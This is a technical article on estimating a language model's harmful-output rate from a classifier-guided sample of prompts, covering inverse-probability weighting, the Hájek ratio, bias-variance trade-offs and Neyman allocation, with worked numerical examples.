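# Estimating a Model's Harmful-Output Rate from a Classifier-Guided Sample of Prompts

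## The rate to be estimated and the limits of a random sample

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the share of prompts in a defined set to which the model gives a harmful response. Developers use it to decide whether a model is fit for release and whether a new version is safer than the old one. The rate is hard to measure because a well-trained model rarely produces harmful outputs, and because review by qualified experts (clinicians, chemists, trained policy reviewers) is slow and expensive. A developer may have a million prompts but be able to afford expert review of only two thousand outputs.

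Survey statisticians have worked on problems of this kind for most of a century, and their methods apply here. A low-compute classifier scores every prompt, and prompts with high scores are more likely to be selected for review. The estimator then weights each reviewed output by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling suspicious prompts does not inflate the estimated rate. Giving every prompt the same chance of selection is simpler, but it works badly when harm is rare, which is the main reason to use the more complex method.

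### The pool and the target

The *pool* is a fixed, finite list of N prompts, each with one saved output. The *score* is the classifier's number for a prompt or output, and it is available for the whole pool. A *review* is the expensive human or expert judgment of whether an output is harmful. Let yᵢ be 1 if a correct review would judge the output to prompt i harmful, and 0 otherwise. The target is

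p = (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

The classifier's score does not appear in this formula, so a poor classifier cannot change p, although it can make an estimate of p less precise. A different definition of harm or a different list of prompts can change p. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the way testers elicit outputs, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model, and that a change in any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

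The following example pool has a true rate of 0.1%. The classifier's scores divide it into three bands.

| Score band | Prompts | Harmful outputs | Rate within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 360 | 0.4% |
| Low | 900,000 | 140 | 0.016% |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Half of the harmful outputs come from the 1% of prompts that the classifier scores highest, but 140 come from the 900,000 prompts it scores lowest. The developer knows the scores and the size of each band, but not how many harmful outputs each band contains, and can pay for 2,000 reviews.

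### Three rates that go by the same name

The formula above gives the share of harmful outputs in a fixed, saved set. People often quote this share as if it were one of two other quantities.

One of these, the regeneration rate, is the average chance of harm when the model generates new outputs. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless output on one run and a harmful one on the next. If qᵢ is the chance that a new output to prompt i is harmful, the regeneration rate is (1/N) Σ qᵢ. In a large pool, this rate will be close to the share of saved outputs that are harmful, provided the developer saved one random output per prompt at the settings used in deployment. If 1,000 harmful outputs are expected among a million independent ones, the standard deviation of the count across complete regenerations is at most 32.

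Agreement is much weaker for individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority label over 20 runs, and the two disagreed for about 7.5% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 313 plainly harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful output. After 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. Neither figure estimates the average chance of harm, which is the average of the qᵢ. A request that goes wrong once in 10,000 runs counts fully towards the 74.0% but adds almost nothing to the average, and the 1.6% comes from outputs that were not drawn at random.

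The other quantity weights each prompt by how often it occurs in use. If prompt i occurs cᵢ times, the usage-weighted rate is Σ cᵢyᵢ / Σ cᵢ. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines its metric for the image-sharing platform Pinterest this way, as the fraction of a day's views that went to violating content, because one item may get many views and another none. The two rates can differ a lot. Suppose the 1,000 prompts with harmful outputs in the example pool are odd requests that occur once each, while the other 999,000 occur ten times each. The usage-weighted rate is then 0.01%, a tenth of the pool rate. If the pool is a random sample of logged traffic with the repeats left in, the unweighted share of prompts with harmful outputs already estimates the usage-weighted rate for that traffic.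 A developer who removes duplicates to save reviewing effort changes which rate that share estimates, perhaps without noticing.

From here on, p is the share of saved outputs, with every prompt in the pool counting once.

### Where the randomness comes from

Once the outputs are recorded and harm is defined, the yᵢ are a million fixed zeros and ones. The only randomness is in which prompts the developer picks to review. An estimator is *unbiased* if it equals p on average over all the samples that the procedure could have drawn. This definition doesn't require the prompts to be independent or to follow any distribution, so an estimator can be unbiased even if the pool contains many near-copies of one jailbreak. Statisticians call this approach design-based inference because its guarantees come from the sampling design.

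*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that estimates how many records meet a plain-language criterion. The system has no time to consult its judge when a query arrives, so it models each verdict as a coin flip whose probability depends on a classifier's score, and it widens the interval in case that model is wrong. An estimate based on actual reviews of a random sample doesn't need such a model. The system's sampling method doesn't depend on the model either, and is worth copying. The system ranks records by a seeded hash and keeps the 1,000 with the smallest values. Repeating a query returns the same sample, so nobody can keep redrawing it until they get an estimate they prefer.

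A random sample's guarantee applies only to the pool it was drawn from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations to OpenAI models and measured how often the new final response broke a rule. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Future traffic may differ even from the kinds of traffic they included. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons.

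Williams and colleagues also measured how an ill-matched pool affects forecast error. Their forecasts differed from the rates seen after release by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent production conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Reviewing more WildChat outputs would have made the estimate of the WildChat rate more precise, but it would not have reduced the mismatch between WildChat and the conversations that followed release.

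### What 2,000 random reviews buy

Suppose the developer draws 2,000 prompts so that every set of 2,000 is equally likely, and reports the harmful share among them, p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of harmful outputs found and n the number of reviews. Each prompt has the same *inclusion probability*, n/N or 0.2%, and p̂ is unbiased. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1 − n/N) × N/(N − 1) × p(1 − p)/n.

The first factor, the finite-population correction, accounts for reviewers never seeing the same prompt twice. It is 0.998 here, and the second factor is even closer to 1, so neither makes a practical difference. The standard error is therefore about √(0.001 × 0.999 / 2,000) ≈ 0.00071, or 0.071 percentage points, which is 71% of the true rate of 0.1%.

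The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated samples, but a developer who draws only one sample can get a rate far from the true one. Reviewers find two harmful outputs on average, and each one moves the estimate by 0.05 percentage points. They find none 13.5% of the time (0.999 to the power 2,000), in which case the developer reports a rate of zero. About 14% of the time they find four or more, and the reported rate is at least double the true one.

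For rare harms, the relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs found. With two expected finds, it is 71%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 91,000 reviews of the example pool, more than 45 times the budget. A smaller pool would hardly help, since pool size affects the standard error only through the finite-population correction. Comparisons between models are no more precise. If a new version cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the developer reviewed 2,000 random outputs from each version independently, the difference of 0.05 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.087 percentage points.

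A sample with no harmful outputs needs separate treatment, because substituting p̂ = 0 into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero even though the true rate is still uncertain. The usual remedy is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical trials in 1983. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean reviews is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. The bound is slightly conservative when no item is reviewed twice, because each clean review then raises the share of harmful outputs among the remaining prompts. For 2,000 clean reviews the bound is 0.15%, or 1,500 harmful outputs in the example pool. To rule out a true rate of 0.1% at the same 95% level, the developer would need 2,995 clean reviews.

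Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two candidate rates. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes them. For 2,000 prompts the ratio is 0.37, which is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Common harms take far fewer prompts to detect. At a true rate of 1%, a run of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of being clean, so a plain random sample may be all a developer needs.

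### Why the flagged share is not the rate

Reviewing only the prompts that the classifier scores highest finds more harmful outputs but cannot estimate the rate for the whole pool. If all 2,000 reviews go to the high band of the example pool, reviewers find 100 harmful outputs on average, instead of the two expected from a random sample. The harmful share is then 5%, fifty times the pool rate. Multiplying that share by the high band's 1% of the pool gives 0.05%, which correctly estimates the number of harmful outputs in the high band per pool prompt. This estimate leaves out the 500 harmful outputs elsewhere in the pool, and the sample provides no information about them.

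There is also no standard factor for converting a flagged share into a pool rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues published both the unsafe share on "Challenging Prompts" and the rate in ordinary production traffic. OpenAI selects Challenging Prompts from production because earlier models handled them badly. The last column below gives the ratio of the two figures.

| Category | Unsafe share on selected prompts | Rate per 100,000 production turns | Ratio |
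|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Violence is more than twice as frequent as sexual content on the selected prompts but about an eighth as frequent in production. The selected prompts also tracked changes over time poorly. Across three model releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The selected prompts showed the right direction of change in seven of them, compared with 12 for the replayed random sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning from earlier cards that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic.

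### Rates that one developer has published

OpenAI's figures for rare harms in real use differ in what they count. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure for suicidal planning or intent was 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first two figures differ sevenfold because one counts users and the other counts messages.

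All of these describe what users wrote. For the model's own failures in production traffic, OpenAI reported only relative changes, drops of 65% to 80% in responses that did not meet its standards, and a reader cannot calculate a harmful-output rate from those alone. OpenAI also reported that the new model was between 91% and 97% compliant on test conversations, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty and warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It said the prevalence estimates might "change materially" as methods and users changed, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful would also flag harmless conversations. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The post gave no sample sizes or intervals for the prevalence figures.

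The 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues comes much closer to estimating p. For GPT-5.4, it reports 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 assistant turns, 5.2 for responses that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs, and 32.1 for encouraging emotional reliance, based on about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. It describes the uniform sampling, the exclusions and the labelling. Another model did all the labelling, which made a sample of this size practical. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a developer whose experts could review only 2,000 randomly sampled turns would have about a one in fourteen chance of finding any violations.

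A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for its new model and a rate of about 0.02% for bad mental-health responses. Compared with the GPT-5.4 figures, the harassment rate is lower by a factor of seven and the rate of bad mental-health responses is roughly four times as high. Neither change can safely be credited to the model alone, because the card reports significant changes to the pipeline since the previous card and cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

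Even with model graders and hundreds of thousands of conversations, uniform sampling can't estimate very low rates. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its method can estimate at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the resulting bias.

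## Weighting reviewed prompts by their chance of selection

To correct for a skewed sample, the estimator counts a harmful output as ten if its prompt had a one-in-ten chance of review, and as 1,800 if its prompt had a one-in-1,800 chance. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe a weight as the number of population units that one sampled unit represents. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who proposed in 1943 that sampled units should count for more if they were less likely to be selected. Zhao traces the general form to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The 1943 estimator uses the chance of picking a prompt on one draw, while the 1952 estimator uses the prompt's inclusion probability, which is its chance of appearing in the sample at all.

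### The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator

Suppose the developer picks prompts one at a time and returns each to the pool before the next draw, so that the same prompt can come up twice. On every draw, prompt i has the *draw probability* dᵢ, and the dᵢ add up to 1 over the pool. After n draws the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of the harmful-output rate is

p̂_HH = (1/N) × (1/n) Σ yᵢ/dᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n draws and counts a prompt again each time it comes up.

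The estimator p̂_HH is unbiased. A single draw picks prompt i with probability dᵢ and contributes yᵢ/dᵢ, so its expected contribution is Σ dᵢ × (yᵢ/dᵢ) = Σ yᵢ, the number of harmful outputs in the pool. The mean of n draws has the same expected value, and dividing that by N gives p.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Reviewing the same output twice wastes expert time, so a developer will normally want a sample without repeats. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave an estimator for that case. It uses the inclusion probability πᵢ of each prompt:

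p̂_HT = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum now runs over the distinct prompts in the sample.

To see that the estimator is unbiased, let Iᵢ be 1 if prompt i is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimator is (1/N) Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the whole pool. Only the Iᵢ are random, and the average of Iᵢ is πᵢ by definition, so the average of the estimator is (1/N) Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = p. This argument doesn't require the selections to be independent, so it holds for any sampling procedure, including one that picks prompts in clusters, provided the πᵢ are correct. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes that the πᵢ add up to the expected number of reviews, which also follows from the average of Iᵢ being πᵢ.

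The estimator also works for draws with replacement, if the developer counts each distinct prompt once and uses the correct inclusion probability. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* give this as πᵢ = 1 − (1 − dᵢ)ⁿ, one minus the chance that all n draws miss the prompt. For small probabilities, ndᵢ is almost equal to πᵢ, but using it introduces a small error. With 2,000 draws and dᵢ = 0.00005, ndᵢ is 0.1 and πᵢ is 0.0952, so a developer who removes the repeats and divides by 0.1 will underestimate the harm among such prompts by about 5%.

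### When the proofs hold

Both proofs require every harmful prompt to have a positive probability of selection. If πᵢ is zero, prompt i never enters the sample, and no weighting of the other prompts can correct for its absence. Harmless prompts may have zero probability without biasing either estimator, because they contribute nothing to the sum. This exception has little practical use, because a developer who knew which prompts were harmless would not need the reviews.

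The developer must also know the probabilities. If the developer divides by a wrong value π̃ᵢ, the average estimate becomes (1/N) Σ yᵢπᵢ/π̃ᵢ, so each harmful output counts πᵢ/π̃ᵢ times instead of once. The proof does not require an accurate classifier. Even if a prompt's score is badly wrong, its inclusion probability is still known as long as the developer recorded the rule that turned scores into probabilities.

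### Every possible sample from a pool of four

In an example pool of four prompts, the first and last have harmful outputs, so y = (1, 0, 0, 1) and the true rate is 0.5. The inclusion probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the developer decides independently whether to include each prompt. There are 16 possible samples but only four possible estimates, because prompts 2 and 3 add zero whether or not they are included. Including prompt 1 adds 1/(4 × 0.8) = 0.3125 to the estimate, and including prompt 4 adds 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625.

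| Harmful prompts in the sample | Chance | Estimate | Chance × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 1 only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.3125 | 0.15 |
| Prompt 4 only | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.9375 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.50 |

The average is exactly 0.5, although no single sample gives 0.5. The most common estimate, 0.3125, is well below the true value, but the overestimates in the last two rows offset it.

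The same pool illustrates both ways the proof can fail. If prompt 4 had no chance of selection, the average estimate would be 0.25 instead of the true rate of 0.5. If the developer kept the original sampling plan but wrongly assumed every prompt had a 0.5 chance of selection, the average would be (0.8/0.5 + 0.4/0.5)/4 = 0.6.

The formula can give estimates above 1. If prompt 4 had an inclusion probability of 0.2, finding only that prompt would give an estimate of 1.25, or a harmful-output rate of 125%. Capping estimates at 1 would make them more sensible, but the average estimate would then be too low.

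### Poisson sampling and the variance

Statisticians call this independent selection *Poisson sampling*. It is easy to do on a large pool. The developer gives each prompt a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the output for review if the number is below πᵢ. The selection is reproducible if the numbers come from a seeded hash, like the one Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use to fix their sample.

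The variance is simple because the prompts do not affect one another. Each Iᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the estimator multiplies it by the constant yᵢ/(Nπᵢ), so

Var(p̂_HT) = (1/N²) Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

For the pool of four, this gives a variance of (1/16)(0.2/0.8 + 0.6/0.4) = 0.109, so the standard error is 0.33. Penn State gives the general formula, which has an extra term for each pair of prompts. The term depends on the difference between the chance of selecting both prompts and the product of their separate chances. Under Poisson sampling this difference is zero, so the extra terms are also zero.

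Harmless prompts add nothing to the variance, and each harmful one adds roughly 1/πᵢ. The effect is large in the example pool. Suppose the developer expects to review 1,000 prompts from the high band and 500 each from the middle and low bands. This split is arbitrary and not the best one.

| Score band | Inclusion probability | Weight | Expected harmful finds | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
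| High | 1 in 10 | 10 | 50 | 1.4% |
| Middle | 1 in 180 | 180 | 2 | 20.1% |
| Low | 1 in 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.08 | 78.5% |

Reviewers find 52 harmful outputs on average, compared with two from a random sample of the same size, but the standard error falls only from 71% of the true rate to 57%. With 52 harmful outputs, the square-root rule for equally weighted samples would give 14%. The actual error is larger because most of the uncertainty comes from 140 harmful outputs that reviewers will probably never see. Most of those they do find are in the high band, where the estimate was already precise.

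About 92.5% of samples contain no harmful find from the low band. A typical one has 50 finds from the high band and two from the middle, so the developer estimates (50 × 10 + 2 × 180)/1,000,000, or 0.086%. In the other 7.5%, a single low-band find adds 0.18 percentage points, almost twice the true rate, and raises the estimate to around 0.27%. The average estimate over all samples is exactly 0.1%.

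A single harmful prompt can add even more error if the classifier is confident that it is harmless. If the prompt's inclusion probability is one in a million, it alone adds a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself. Almost every sample will miss the prompt, so the developer will see no sign of this error in the results. A variance estimate from the same sample will usually miss it too.

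Poisson sampling also makes the number of reviews random. For the split above, its standard deviation is about 44, so a developer with a hard limit of 2,000 reviews should set the expected number slightly lower. Fixed-size designs remove this variation but bring back the terms for pairs of prompts.

The choice of estimator matters little on a large pool. With the same split, 2,000 draws with replacement and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator give a standard error only 0.1% larger than Poisson sampling and Horvitz–Thompson. The choice can matter more in a small population. Penn State lists every possible sample of two draws, with replacement, from three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat and have draw probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both estimators average 42, the true total, but the variance is 34.67 for Hansen–Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz–Thompson. When the largest farm is drawn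 twice, Horvitz–Thompson counts it once and gives 33.3, while a sample of the two largest farms gives 54.9. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimates for the same two samples are 50 and 43.3. Such repeats are common in this example but rare with 2,000 draws from a million prompts.

### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is a story about a circus, which Basu told in *The Circus Example* (1971).

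A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer thinks this is still true, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this plan is not random and cannot give an unbiased estimate. They compromise on a lottery that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The lottery picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99, which is far too low. If the lottery had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight, which is far too high.

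Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes 99% of the time and 19,600 tonnes 1% of the time. Weighted by those probabilities, the estimates average 200 tonnes, as the proof shows they must. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), a later commentary, stresses that the estimate is far from the true total in every sample the lottery can produce, while the owner's estimate is close to it.

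The arbitrary split of the example pool has a milder form of the problem in the Jumbo example. Most samples give an estimate that is somewhat too low, and a few give one that is much too high. The high estimates occur when the sample includes a harmful prompt from the low band, which, like Jumbo, has a small chance of selection and therefore a large weight.

### The Hájek ratio

Jaroslav Hájek answered Basu in the discussion of the 1971 essay. As Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount, Hájek's reply was that the estimator becomes more useful in combination with a ratio. The simplest version divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known pool size:

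p̂_H = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ),

with both sums over the reviewed prompts. The denominator is itself a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of N. If a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted prompts, the numerator and denominator both tend to be too large, and the errors partly cancel. With one elephant, the weights cancel completely. The estimated average is the weight of whichever elephant the lottery picked, and the estimated total is 50 times that, which for Sambo is the owner's own figure.

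Hájek's fuller version also uses the old records, multiplying the herd's total weight three years ago by the ratio of the selected elephant's present weight to its weight then. The estimate would be reasonable even if Jumbo were selected, provided the elephants had all grown by a similar proportion.

The ratio is slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a guide to weights in survey experiments, puts the bias under independent selection at order one over the expected sample size, so it shrinks as the sample grows. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) says the bias is generally small enough that the ratio has a lower mean squared error than the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It considers the latter rarely a good choice in practice because it is unstable in small samples.

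That advice does not fully apply to rare harms. Datta and Polson list three situations that favour the ratio: outcomes close to their mean, a sample size that varies by chance, and large outcomes paired with small inclusion probabilities. A useful classifier creates the opposite of the third situation, because it gives harmful prompts larger inclusion probabilities. In the pool of four, the ratio averages 0.547 instead of 0.5 if an empty sample counts as zero, and its root mean squared error is 0.353, compared with 0.331 for Horvitz–Thompson. In the example pool, 99.9% of the outcomes are zero, so the ratio's denominator corrects little. The standard errors of the two estimators differ by less than 0.2% there, and the ratio's bias is about 0.1% of the true rate.

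If the developer estimates the harmless share instead, almost every prompt contributes to the sum, and the standard error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate rises to 4 percentage points around a true value of 99.9%. Nearly half of all samples would give a harmless share above 100%. The ratio estimate of the harmless share is one minus the ratio estimate of the harmful share, so its standard error stays at 0.057 percentage points. Under Poisson sampling, the ratio estimate is therefore the better choice for measuring something common, such as how often a model complies with ordinary requests.

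Even where the ratio estimator reduces error, its intervals may contain the true value less often. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compares the two estimators on thinned financial data. With 5% of the Hong Kong data retained, the Horvitz–Thompson intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time and the ratio estimator's intervals 84.9%. But the Horvitz–Thompson estimates had about twice the mean absolute error.

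The two estimators also need different information. Horvitz–Thompson needs N and the inclusion probabilities of the harmful prompts that reviewers find. The ratio does not need N, and an error that multiplies every probability by the same factor cancels out. But it needs relative probabilities for all the reviewed prompts, including harmless ones, and every prompt in the pool must have some chance of selection. If the developer excludes a large group of harmless prompts from sampling, the denominator estimates only the number of remaining prompts, so the ratio is too high.

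### Trading bias for variance

Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An unbiased estimator can have arbitrarily large variance, so an estimator with a small bias can be closer to the truth in most samples.

Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, replace very small inclusion probabilities in the formula with a larger threshold, which caps the weights. In one simulation they used Poisson sampling on 3,000 units, a third of them with an inclusion probability of 0.2, a third with 0.08 and a third with 0.001. Treating the 0.001 as 0.08 cut the variance from 0.1187 to 0.0029 and the mean squared error by 37%, but nearly all of the remaining error was bias. The cap reduces the weight of a third of the population from 1,000 to 12.5, so the estimate falls about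 a third short of the truth on average. This bias is a serious drawback if the harmful outputs might come from that third.

The developer can make the same trade in the example pool by capping all weights at 180, so that a harmful output found in the low band counts for a tenth of its proper weight. The average estimate drops from 1,000 harmful outputs to 874, but the root mean squared error falls from 566 to 296, a clear improvement for a single estimate. If the developer averages estimates from 52 independent samples, the unbiased estimator has an error of 79 and the capped one 131, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. The bias also depends on how much harm the low band contains, which is what the developer knows least about. If the low band contained 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 140, the capped estimate would be 900 too low on average.

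Changing the sampling plan avoids that trade-off. Penn State points out that the Hansen–Hurwitz variance would be zero if the draw probabilities were exactly proportional to the outcomes. Basu's lottery instead made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be picked as any other elephant, although the elephants' weights were broadly similar. If the probabilities had been proportional to the old weights, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have been close to the truth whichever elephant was picked, again assuming similar growth.

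An output is either harmful or not, and no classifier can match that exactly, but a developer can still raise the smallest inclusion probabilities before drawing the sample. Moving 500 of the expected reviews from the high band to the low band reduces the standard error from 57% of the true rate to 45% without introducing bias, but reviewers would then find about 27 harmful outputs instead of 52.

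## Turning classifier scores into selection probabilities

In the last section, moving 500 reviews from the high band of the example pool to the low band made the estimate more precise. To find the best split, the developer needs a formula that links each prompt's chance of harm to the selection probability that gives the least variance.

### The square-root rule

The developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful, but the scores help predict it. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i is harmful, given its score. If 4 in every 1,000 prompts with a certain score have harmful outputs, pᵢ is 0.004 for every prompt with that score. Each output is already either harmful or not, and pᵢ only describes what the developer can infer before review.

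Under Poisson sampling, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is (1/N²) Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. Replacing each unknown yᵢ with its expected value pᵢ gives the variance to expect before any review:

(1/N²) × (Σ pᵢ/πᵢ − Σ pᵢ).

The second sum doesn't depend on the sampling plan. The developer therefore wants to make Σ pᵢ/πᵢ as small as possible, subject to the πᵢ adding up to the budget of n reviews. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit:

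(Σ √pᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/πᵢ) × (Σ πᵢ) = n × Σ pᵢ/πᵢ.

The two sides are equal only when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, so the best plan is

πᵢ = n × √pᵢ / Σ √pⱼ.

If the formula gives some prompts a probability above 1, the developer reviews all of those and applies the formula to the rest with the remaining budget.

A prompt that is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should therefore be only 10 times as likely to be selected, because increasing πᵢ has diminishing returns. A small increase in πᵢ reduces the variance at a rate of pᵢ/πᵢ², which falls quickly as πᵢ grows. If the riskier prompt were 100 times as likely to be selected, a small increase in the safer prompt's probability would reduce the variance 100 times as much as the same increase in the riskier prompt's.

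Selecting prompts in proportion to pᵢ itself is no better than ignoring the scores. With πᵢ = npᵢ/Σpⱼ, each term pᵢ/πᵢ equals Σpⱼ/n, so the N terms add up to (N/n) Σpⱼ. Uniform sampling, with πᵢ = n/N, gives the same total. The proportional plan reduces the error from risky prompts but increases the error from safe ones by the same amount.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proved the square-root rule for tests of simulated robots and cars, where the same starting position can lead to failure on one run and not on another. The paper contrasts this with the case where the starting position determines the outcome and the best plan is to sample only the failures, which is the zero-variance plan from the wheat farms example. The square root comes from not knowing which of several similar prompts has the harmful output.

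### Neyman allocation for score bands

Many developers will find it simpler to divide the pool into score bands, fix the number of reviews in each and pick prompts at random within the band. If band h has Nₕ prompts and nₕ reviews, each of its prompts has an inclusion probability of nₕ/Nₕ. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then the average of the harmful shares found in the bands, weighted by band size. When reviewers see only a small part of each band, its variance is close to

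Σ (Nₕ/N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ,

where pₕ is the harmful-output rate within band h. The same inequality shows that the variance is least when nₕ is proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), the size of the band times the standard deviation of its outcomes.

Statisticians call this split *Neyman allocation*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman and applies it to pools of machine-learning test items, adding a rule that each band gets at least one review. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) used it with ten bands of classifier scores to estimate how much of the discussion on Reddit is political.

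Neyman allocation includes the factor 1 − pₕ because the number of reviews in each band is fixed, so a band in which 95% of outputs are harmful is as easy to measure as one in which 5% are. For rare harms, the factor is close to 1 and the two rules give nearly the same allocation. In the example pool, the square-root rule gives an expected 233 reviews in the high band, 594 in the middle and 1,172 in the low, while Neyman allocation gives 228, 595 and 1,176.

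Errors in the pₕ don't bias the estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any split of the reviews that gives every band at least one.

### The best split of the example pool

| Score band | Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) | Reviews | Weight | Expected harmful finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,179 | 228 | 44 | 11.4 |
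| Middle | 5,681 | 595 | 151 | 2.4 |
| Low | 11,224 | 1,176 | 765 | 0.2 |

The standard error is 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a uniform sample of the same size. The variance is lower by a factor of 2.7, so the 2,000 reviews give the same precision as about 5,500 reviews of uniformly sampled prompts.

Nearly 60% of the reviews go to the band with the lowest scores. A low-band prompt is about 320 times less likely to be harmful than a high-band one, so the square-root rule gives it about an eighteenth of the chance of selection. But the low band has 90 times as many prompts, so it receives five times as many reviews. Reviewers will find no harmful output there in about five samples out of six. Those reviews still improve the estimate, because they reduce the weight of any harmful output found there. Each one adds 0.077 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.18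 under the last section's split of 1,000, 500 and 500.

A developer who judges a sample by how many harmful outputs it contains will put most of the reviews in the high band. With 1,400 reviews in the high band, 500 in the middle and 100 in the low, reviewers find 72 harmful outputs on average, compared with 14 under the best split and two in a uniform sample. But the standard error is 0.115 percentage points, which is worse than under uniform sampling. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If a band receives a share a of the reviews and its best share is a\*, the variance is the minimum variance multiplied by Σ (a\*)²/a, summed over the bands. For this split the multiplier is 7.3. The low band contributes 6.9 of that, because it receives 5% of the reviews and its best share is 59%.

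The formula still works well with smaller errors. The split of 500, 500 and 1,000 at the end of the last section has only 10% more variance than the best one. An even split, with a third of the reviews in each band, requires no estimate of the harm in each band. It has 34% more variance than the best split but still halves the variance of uniform sampling. Dividing the reviews in proportion to band size, at 20, 180 and 1,800, reduces the variance of uniform sampling by less than 3%, so nearly all the benefit of the bands comes from sampling them at different rates.

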